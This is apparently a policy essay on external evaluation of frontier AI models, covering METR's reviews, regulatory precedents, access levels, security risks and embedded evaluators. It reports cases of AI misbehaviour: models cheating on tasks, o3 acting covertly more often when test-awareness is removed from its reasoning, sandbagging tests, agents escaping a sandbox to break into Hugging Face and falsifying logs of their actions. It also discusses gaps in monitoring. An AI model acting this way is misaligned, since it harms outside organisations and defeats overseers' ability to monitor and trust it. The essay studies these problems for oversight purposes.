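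METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence outside the original report. The public had been using Opus 4.6 for months with no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field, and METR had its own test results. From the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed (METR, 2026).

As in March, there are two versions of the review. The updated one drops a significant issue about the miscounted answer and a minor one about Anthropic leaving out the word "modest" when describing the survey. METR wrote this version expecting Anthropic to make corrections, so it doesn't confirm that Anthropic made them. The expected corrections wouldn't resolve METR's other objections. Under the terms of both reviews, Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

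The May review counts partly against Shlegeris's argument. Outside facts may be a small share of the total, but here they changed whether METR accepted the conclusion. METR's experience of running trials also helped it see what was wrong with the survey. But METR had published its time horizons, so a separate analyst could have used them too.

### Both jobs in one report

METR both generated facts and analysed them for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also shared private information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which private facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. It assessed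 each company's use of AI from 16 February to 16 March, rather than a single model just before its release.

METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the facts by means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

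The report presents facts and judgement in separate sections. A reader can accept METR's six key facts and still disagree about what "plausibly" or "highly robust" should mean.

The terms were lenient towards the companies, any of which could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information in the report. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were cut. It also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It objected to few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

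This is an argument for splitting the work, because an analyst who never needs to go back for more access can be blunter. But that analyst would also have seen less. In its June progress report, METR (2026) says its broad analysis and deep access let it reach a conclusion without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

### How public health divided the work

American regulators had a similar argument about toxic chemicals. Their decisions on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde were controversial, and Congress ordered a study of whether to separate the scientific analysis from the policy decisions. The National Research Council published the study in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually known as the Red Book.

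The Red Book defines risk assessment as using the facts to work out how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. It defines risk management as weighing the policy options and choosing one, taking account of economic, social and political concerns. It therefore separates judging from deciding, whereas Shlegeris separates measuring from judging.

The book recommended that agencies keep assessment and management distinct in their thinking and their documents. It also recommended that they write down each assessment, explain its assumptions and have independent scientists review it. But it advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation, because the main problem was a lack of data, which a reorganisation wouldn't fix. A separate body would also respond more slowly to regulators' needs, and could disrupt communication between scientists and decision-makers.

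*Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Academies' Red Book, describes one separation of risk assessment from regulation that was already breaking down. Congress had expected the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, to base its standards on the work of a separate research institute. Then a court told OSHA to review all the relevant studies itself. OSHA was also building up its own scientific staff, and it began to do its own risk assessments. For substances that cause cancer, it tried to divide assessment and standard-setting between two of its offices, but it had so few people that some did both jobs.

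The committee had only a handful of agencies to compare, and they differed in many ways besides structure. It found no clear advantage in any one structure and admitted that predicting the effects of a reorganisation was a matter of judgement. Its conceptual distinction lasted anyway, and the Environmental Protection Agency says it built the book's principles into its practices.

For food safety, the EU assigns scientific advice and policy decisions to separate institutions. After several food crises, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) set up the European Food Safety Authority to give independent scientific advice, and EU institutions and member states decide what to do with it. The EU's general budget funds the authority, which can speak to the public on its own initiative and can refuse or amend a request for an opinion if it gives reasons.

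EU lawmakers shared the Red Book's worry about isolation, and in the preamble to the European Union regulation they called for a stronger link between risk assessors and risk managers. They also accepted that science sometimes can't provide everything a decision needs, and that economic, ethical and other factors are legitimate considerations. In 2019 lawmakers added rules requiring transparency at every stage, from the wording of the request for advice to the final decision. This suggests that separate institutions also need rules for how work passes between them.

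This arrangement doesn't fit AI companies well. In food safety, public bodies assess and manage the risk, whereas a frontier developer usually manages the risk of its own model and supplies much of the evidence. Making the assessors independent protects their judgement, but a company with a commercial interest in the outcome still makes the decision.

### Can anyone judge a risk without weighing the harm?

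William Ruckelshaus, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency in 1983, wanted a strict separation. He said that risk assessment must rest on "scientific evidence and scientific consensus only" (quoted in the magazine Regulation, 1991). The Red Book was less strict. It accepted that scientists have to fill gaps in the data and that policy choices can affect how they do so.

Philosophers have a more general objection, the argument from inductive risk, which Richard Rudner set out in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing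 science.

Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. In studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting a borderline case as a tumour risks unnecessary regulation, and not counting it risks people's health. Douglas thinks the consequences of being wrong can affect how much evidence we should demand, but that values can't replace evidence, so hoping that a chemical is safe is no reason to believe that it is.

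METR had its own borderline case in the runs where Sol cheated. Its usual rule counts such runs as failures, which could make a capable model look weaker than it is, while excluding them could make it look stronger than it is. METR had to choose which error to risk before it had said anything about what society should tolerate.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let someone else decide what to do. Rudner had already considered this, and argued that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is correct. Jeffrey's advice is still useful, because a regulator can do more with a probability and an error range than with the word "safe". But when METR tested Sol, the error range it got under its usual rule didn't include the estimate it got by leaving out the cheating runs.

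Another reply, from Isaac Levi in 1960, is that scientists commit themselves to shared standards of evidence, so they don't have to weigh the practical consequences each time. The Red Book similarly proposed that regulatory agencies choose their methods in advance, such as the formula for estimating the effect of a low dose from high-dose experiments. But somebody still has to choose the methods. OSHA's 1980 guidelines on cancer reflected the policy views of its senior officials, and the next leadership planned to change them. The guidelines at least made those views visible and gave people outside the agency something specific to criticise.

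A third reply, which Gregor Betz defended in 2013, is that scientists can hedge their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them. METR's "plausibly" is such a hedge. But a heavily hedged finding may not help the person who has to act on it.

EU food law deals with the problem by letting risk managers decide what to do when the science is uncertain. If an assessment finds a possible harm to health but the science remains uncertain, they can take provisional measures until better evidence arrives. This works only if the assessors report the uncertainty to them. Researchers still make the choices that Douglas found inside the research, but the largest choice is left to somebody who answers to the public.

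### Where the values enter a capability threshold

Anthropic had to make several choices before it could assess whether Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold. It took the ability to replace an entry-level researcher as the warning sign. It could have picked a higher level of skill, or a lower one, which would give more warning but trigger more false alarms. It also decided how far ahead to look and how much the surrounding software might improve.

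The developer must then decide how sure it needs to be that the model is below the threshold. Suppose treating a safe model as dangerous causes a loss of C, through delays and unnecessary safeguards, and treating a dangerous model as safe causes a loss of H. If the probability that the model is dangerous is p, it makes sense to treat it as safe only when p × H is less than (1 − p) × C, which means p must be below C / (C + H).

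If the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit is 50%. If missing a dangerous model is 99 times worse, the limit is 1%.

Anthropic's survey could therefore show that the model was safe enough only to someone who considered the two mistakes about equally bad, and probably nobody at Anthropic does. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. Either change would improve the measurement, but no survey can determine whether 1% is low enough, because that depends on H.

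The developer bears much of C, since it loses sales and time, while most of H would fall on people outside the company. A developer that sets its own limit therefore has a reason to set it too high. A public body would have a better claim to set the limit, though it would also need to consider what the public loses when a useful model is delayed. Evaluators can help whoever decides by giving probabilities rather than verdicts and by showing how the result changes under different assumptions.

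## How much access do outside tests need?

How precisely an evaluator can estimate a probability depends partly on what the developer lets it see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things usually grouped together as "access": use of the model, information about it, and time. Use of the model ranges from black-box access (outputs only) through grey-box access (some internal information) to white-box access (the weights and internal workings).

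### What evaluators can't find out without each kind

Evaluators with the least access see only a model's outputs, but these can show a lot. For example, one working exploit proves that a model can write exploits. But outsiders need access before release to find dangers while the developer can still hold the model back. The public version is a poor substitute because its guardrails hide what the model can do, and its usage limits can make a test too small to be statistically meaningful.

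Capability testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, often called a helpful-only model, because refusals hide what the model can do. Many models also run behind separate filters that scan prompts and answers. An evaluator who can switch those filters off can tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter.

An evaluator needs the raw chain of thought to find out why a model did something, since a mistake and a deliberate lie can look the same in the output. But the chain of thought helps only if the model isn't concealing its intentions there. METR credited OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, because such training puts pressure on a model to hide its intentions. Evaluators can't tell from transcripts whether a model was trained this way, so they need the developer to tell them.

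Grey-box access helps evaluators measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model would begin its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who collects 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of never seeing that opening. With log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word, the evaluator could read the 1-in-10,000 probability from a single run.

Fine-tuning is another grey-box method, in which evaluators train the model further on their own data. It gives a better idea of the most a model could do, including after someone has trained it to stop refusing requests. This matters especially for models that customers can fine-tune.

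White-box access lets evaluators examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, for signs that it is concealing something. They can also look for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Charnock and colleagues think backdoors are very hard to detect from outputs, even for someone with the full training dataset. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope.

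Without training information, an evaluator may not know whether a model scored well through skill or because it had memorized answers to test questions in its training data. Evaluators can check whether the model reproduces details of the questions, but only the developer can search the data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of information the company can't publish but can show to evaluators.

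It also helps outside evaluators to see the developer's own test results, because a large gap between the two sets of scores suggests that someone's method is wrong. In 2025, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but such an assurance doesn't let an evaluator judge how good the internal tests were.

### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. It describes three standards that access might meet: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues propose an Access Level (AL) for each.

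| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the EU Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Use of the model | Outputs, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling settings, responses of the filters | Also activations, gradients, custom training objectives, full access to the filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Also detailed test methods and non-public tool settings | Also detailed contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
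| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Might suit | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

Outside evaluators reportedly get less access and time than they need. They usually get black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought, and limited information that they often can't verify. They tend to have days rather than weeks for testing.

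The paper is inconsistent about AL1, its lowest level. Its text describes evaluators with too little time to repeat or redesign their tests, but its table specifies at least 20 working days. If the table is right, some well-known tests in 2025 did not meet AL1, even though that level is supposed to represent accepted practice.

Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within reach. Companies have offered most of its parts at some point, though some of the paper's examples are from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the British and American institutes several versions of their safeguards, along with design details and the filters' scores. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic described giving government researchers models from several stages of development. Government testers therefore seem to have had deeper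 access to safeguards than private evaluators usually get to models.

The levels are based on public information, so private arrangements may be better or worse. The match with the EU Code is only an interpretation, and meeting "best practice" or "the state of the art" doesn't guarantee compliance.

Deeper access of one kind can partly make up for less of another. For example, evaluators who can see log-probabilities need fewer runs, which helps when time is short. But evaluators need time to use the other kinds of access, and they would get little from a large set of internal documents if they had only three days to read them.

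### How long do evaluators get?

The EU Code considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists dates from system cards and evaluators' reports, and most of the testing periods are shorter than that.

| Model | Evaluator | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work took one week | miclchen |
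| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Access four weeks before release | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Access seven days before release | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | miclchen |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some give the length of the work and others the gap before release. Only GPT-5 reaches four weeks. Private red-teaming organisations got access to Sol 23 days before its preview, which is closer to four weeks than most in 2026.

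An evaluator with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests, build special tools for the model or rerun the tests that failed. A short evaluation that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety. METR got the first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November and gave preliminary findings on 14 November, which left little time to recover if anything went wrong.

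If outside testers get more time, the developer has to supervise them for longer and may have to delay a release. Starting the tests earlier also means testing an earlier checkpoint, which may differ more from the model the public gets.

Sometimes outside testers get no time with a model before its release. In September 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, UK AISI was absent from the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release a week earlier, so its absence was not due to a general lack of capacity or willingness to test. eWeek points out that the institute could still find problems later, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

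Longer projects don't guarantee an answer either. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI narrowed their four-month pilot, perhaps too much to allow a definitive finding.

### What developers think is enough

In its 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum describes appropriate access as giving assessors only the minimum information they need, while protecting intellectual property such as weights and training data. The Forum treats outside tests as a complement to internal ones, so assessors don't need to be able to reconstruct the whole case for safety.

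How much access an assessor needs depends on the job. To confirm the developer's results, an assessor may have to repeat the tests, which can require a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The forum admits that this is often difficult to arrange and suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Reading the documents instead is easier, and an assessor can spot a badly designed test that way, but won't catch a mistake in the code that ran it.

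The forum thinks a representative version of the model and the existing documentation may be sufficient for checking the developer's claims by a different method. It says that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". Charnock and colleagues include helpful-only versions in the lowest of their three levels, so they and the forum disagree about the minimum access needed. The forum may be cautious because a leak would hurt its members, or because they benefit when outsiders can't contradict them.

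OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is more concerned with how evaluators use the access they have. Much of it is about the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software that let a model carry out a task. The right harness depends on the claim:

- To estimate what a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget of a capable user.
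- To compare models, it should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed.
- To test safeguards, it should match the attacker it has in mind, including any special software that attacker could build.

The harness (the software that runs the model during a test) and the token budget can change the result a lot. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed earlier steps so that the model kept track of what mattered. In UK AISI's cyber tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI wants reports to note when performance is still rising and to include the expected cost of each success, because an attack that works one time in fifty is still a threat if fifty attempts are cheap.

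A valid report should also explain how the evaluator looked for things that distort scores, including refusals, leaked test questions, broken tasks, shortcuts and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). For example, GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 when METR discounted the runs in which the model had cheated.

This is good advice, and it partly supports the evaluators' requests, because finding the strongest set-up takes time, computing power and help from people who know the model. OpenAI promises guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and it has given METR and Apollo access to reasoning traces since GPT-5. But the playbook doesn't mention weights or activations. It also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, where Apollo thinks black-box tests are failing.

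### When the model knows it is a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), begins with the fact that models increasingly recognise tests, which Apollo calls evaluation awareness. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have speculated in their reasoning that they were being tested.

That matters because Apollo's experiments with OpenAI suggest that models behave differently when they think they're being tested. Apollo edited the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, and measured how often it then acted covertly. When researchers removed passages about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, which required more than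 ordinary black-box access.

Apollo concludes that good behaviour in a black-box test now shows less about how a model will behave in use. The problem is worst for deception, since a deceptive model that recognises the test has a reason to pass it. For example, Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag when it understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. The result may mean that GPT-5.5 doesn't sandbag, or only that it doesn't do so when it suspects a test.

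The chain of thought revealed the problem in that case, but Apollo doesn't expect this to last, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found evaluation awareness in the written reasoning 0.8% of the time. It found unwritten awareness 6.5% of the time using probes, which look for patterns in the activations, and a tool that puts activations into words. With a newer technique, Natural Language Autoencoders, Anthropic found signs of unwritten awareness 16% of the time.

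Apollo's last premise is that activations are harder to disguise than words. Safety training might teach a model to stop expressing a bad goal without removing the goal, and a good enough examination of the model's activations could still find it. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have, at a minimum, access to activations, raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, relevant tools and models with reduced safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of tests by adjusting its activations, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same. More generally, it wants outsiders to have the same access as the developer's own testers unless the company can show that they don't need it.

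### Can white-box methods fill the gap?

The argument is convincing about the weakness of black-box tests but less so about the remedy. Most white-box evidence on closed models comes from their developers, including Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, and that their successes were on models with public weights. Outsiders might do as well on a closed frontier model, but nobody had yet shown that they could.

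Probe results are also hard to verify. A researcher can check a capability test by seeing whether the exploit works, but there is no comparable way to check whether a model recognised a test. The figures of 6.5% and 16% may differ because Anthropic used different methods or samples, and neither gives the true rate. Recognising a test also does not mean cheating on it, since a model could notice that a scenario looks artificial and behave the same way anyway.

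Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested gets closer to showing what it would do if it thought the situation was real. Anthropic tried this on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. But adjusting a model's activations might also change something else, so worse behaviour afterwards could be either how the model usually behaves or a side effect of the adjustment.

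Tlaie and Farrell argue that outsiders should look inside models partly because even the developers have limited insight into how they work. But this also weakens their argument, because if a developer with full access can't explain its own model, an evaluator with the same access for four weeks will probably struggle too. Apollo also claims, without showing it, that training suppresses a model's words more easily than its activations. Developers could in principle train a model in ways that fool the probes, intentionally or not.

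People also disagree about how urgent this is. In a quote in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo said it found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of Opus 4.6. But the model talked so much about being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the model's awareness of being tested wasn't yet distorting the company's results much, but predicted that later models would recognise tests more often and mention it less.

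For now, white-box methods seem better at finding signs of a problem than at ruling one out. A probe that finds signs of deception gives an evaluator something specific to investigate, but if it finds none, the model may be honest or the probe may have missed the deception. There is still good reason to give evaluators white-box access, since an outsider should check a developer's findings about its own model's hidden awareness. Access alone won't make the results useful, a concern raised in Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

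### The security cost

Each additional person with access to a model's internals is someone a thief could hack, bribe or impersonate. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, but a company has to plan for them. Even grey-box access carries some risk, since researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

The most detailed account of these risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It draws on three virtual workshops held between October and December 2025 and on individual consultations. Together these involved 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists, officials and people from the frontier developers. The participants helped build its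 tables during and between the workshops, and they and other specialists reviewed drafts in January and February 2026. Google supported the project.

The main result is the Access–Risk Matrix. Its rows are kinds of access, such as sending prompts, reading a model's internals, changing them, or seeing the training data. Its columns are kinds of harm, such as theft, manipulation, accidental exposure and stolen passwords. Each cell that applies is rated high if the access is a primary way of making the threat worse and the attack would be much harder without it, medium if the access helps meaningfully, and low if it contributes only a little or indirectly.

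The table rates the risk of theft as high when an evaluator can read a model's internals, which is roughly the access Apollo wants. Someone who can read the weights may be able to copy them, and would then have a working copy of the model. The risk from ordinary prompting is rated medium. A thief can train an imitation on the model's answers, but that is slower and the result may be worse.

Hurel and colleagues suggest three kinds of protection against theft. First, the developer can keep the weights in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer from which nobody can export files. The evaluator would send in its analysis code and receive only the results. Second, both sides can limit access to what the evaluation requires, screen staff and review logs of each session. Third, the contract can protect the developer's intellectual property and require the evaluator to destroy its data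 afterwards.

The cell is rather broad for judging Apollo's proposal because it groups weights and activations together. An evaluator looking for hidden awareness needs the activations, but not necessarily a copy of the weights. A service that released only selected activations should be less risky than the rating suggests, though some risk would remain because activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of a model.

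The ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall, since an attacker could plant a backdoor or remove the safeguards for everyone who uses the model later. Developers can contain much of this risk by letting evaluators fine-tune an isolated copy. An account that stays open after a project ends is a danger at any level of access, so automatic expiry is one of the most useful protections, though a simple one.

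The ratings are informed guesses. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Few of their examples involve evaluators. The closest is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including the weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. That leak shows the risk of handing over copies of the weights, but it is less relevant to access through a controlled service.

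The RUSI paper adopts the three access levels so that everyone can use the same terms, but it changes their definitions by moving raw chains of thought from AL1 to AL2. METR's access to Sol would therefore count as black-box under the original definitions and partly grey-box under RUSI's. An evaluator's report is clearer if it lists what the developer provided, as METR's did, than if it only gives a level.

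Tlaie and Farrell describe a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it. In March 2025, they thought this work would be safest on the developer's premises but considered that unfeasible. Developers have since begun to let evaluators in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues for working inside the company, because many risks depend on its procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every model its staff use, and evaluators cannot check those through access to the model alone.

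## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment where the company was testing them, and broke into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These were internal models, so outside evaluators who waited for a finished product would not have tested them before the break-in.

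*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses this incident to argue that evaluators should work inside the companies. The paper comes from GovAI, an AI governance research group, and its lead author also led the paper that proposed the three access levels. OpenAI wasn't the only developer with this problem. Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed three organisations' systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests, and news reports in August described a similar incident involving a Meta model.

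### What tests of a finished model miss

Developers use their most capable models to write code, run experiments, and train and monitor other models. These internal agents may have fewer guardrails than the public versions. Some can access model weights or safety tests, or start a training run. The danger depends on the agents' permissions, which of their actions the company monitors, and how quickly someone reviews an alert, none of which an evaluator can learn by sending prompts to a checkpoint.

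Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80% for its monitors, and OpenAI has reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic. But the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in fell into a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, so high coverage of one kind of activity doesn't rule out a serious gap in another.

A developer could build a copy of its internal set-up for outsiders to test remotely. But outsiders would struggle to verify that the copy matched the original, and it would go out of date whenever staff gave the agents new tools or changed the monitoring. Outsiders might never test some models, because the developer keeps them for its own use and most outside testing happens before a public release.

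Problems can also appear during training and no longer be visible by the end. Apollo worries that a model could start to reason about scheming, then stop writing that reasoning down or learn to phrase it innocently, so that the final checkpoint would look fine. During one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%, and only someone with the earlier checkpoints could see that trend.

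Mistakes in the training set-up are just as hard to spot from outside the company. Anthropic found that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the model's written reasoning in 8% of training episodes. That could have taught the model to be less open in its reasoning.

Evaluators with inside access can still miss severe misalignment. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found none in Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking model, even though it showed a strong tendency to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Third-party evaluators working inside Anthropic would have missed it too if they had run the same tests.

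The training problem is also a weaker reason to send evaluators on site than the internal-use problem. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers can offer earlier checkpoints through the same kind of interface as released models, fairly cheaply and without delaying the release. At first, evaluators could write tests for a developer to run on its own checkpoints. Evaluators have no similar alternative to on-site work when they need to check whether alerts reach a human in time.

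### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, one METR employee attacked part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and security in a pilot that Charnock and colleagues describe as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. It took Anthropic less than 24 hours to fix one of the weaknesses that METR found.

METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is probably the best evidence so far that embedded evaluators find problems that remote testers would miss, though it comes from one exercise by one person.

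The pilot left a lot out. METR's published account doesn't mention any test of what happens after a monitor raises an alert, and Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated the human-review stage. METR and Anthropic only tentatively planned a follow-up. METR also describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix something. That didn't matter much this time because Anthropic acted quickly.

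One-off projects also have a selection problem, because a developer that decides when to invite outsiders in may choose times when it expects a good result.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents involved had behaved. They planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, spread over July and August, because OpenAI agreed to two more visits so that they could clear up questions and address weaknesses in earlier drafts of their report.

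Working inside OpenAI helped the investigators because they could ask how the company had put together the datasets they were analysing. They also asked for a fuller set of transcripts when the first one had limitations. They identified a wish to understand the scorer, the software that graded the agents, as one of the agents' main motivations. Charnock and colleagues connect this with earlier research on o3, which had become more interested in reward during training.

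But the investigation had serious limits:

- The investigators couldn't query the model involved.
- They had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.
- By their estimate, the transcripts left out around 10% of the agents' activity.
- In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques that falsified the record of their actions.
- There were about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

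The AI-assisted analysis alone cost about $400,000 in model use. A small nonprofit couldn't afford many investigations like this unless someone else supplied the computing power. More staff and more days would have helped with the reading, but no amount of access after the event could recover the missing activity.

### The pledges of September

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. They would have ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk-assessment teams. Amodei considers such evaluators key to verifying that developers follow the safety practices they describe in public.

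According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but Mowshowitz thinks Altman promised much more.

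"Employee-like" is a loose term, since a receptionist and a head of security are both employees. Charnock and colleagues make it more precise by comparing evaluators with staff who do similar risk assessments, or with senior alignment researchers. Under that definition, an evaluator should see what an insider doing the same job would see, but wouldn't need to see everything.

Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle concerned time to fix problems before publication.

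### How Anthropic and OpenAI carried out their promises

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees get company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. It also works with SecureBio and is in early discussions with Hugging Face.

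Anthropic compares the METR team to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is a little generous, because bank examiners act for a regulator and a bank can't simply dismiss them, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic seems to recognise that governments may need a role, since it aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence.

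The first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November, each with a narrower job. Apollo will study whether models try to subvert the people overseeing them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of monitoring.

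Transluce's six-week review of alignment tests starts in early December. Transluce will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, along with their raw chains of thought and many transcripts from past training and testing. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right given that audience.

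| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six from METR | Six from Apollo, plus staff from Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Systems | Internal tools, with access similar to that of internal risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, depending on the project |
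| Contact with employees | Broadly similar to that of internal risk teams, under Amodei's proposal | For Apollo, pre-approved employees, and others on request |
| Who grants further access | Presumably Anthropic, which controls the systems | OpenAI; Transluce can take disagreements to executives and a board committee |

The table compares Anthropic's general promise with OpenAI's detailed terms, which may make Anthropic look better than it is. METR could face restrictions there that nobody has described. Even so, the two companies approach access differently. Anthropic bases it on what its own risk assessors can see, while OpenAI grants what it considers necessary for a particular task.

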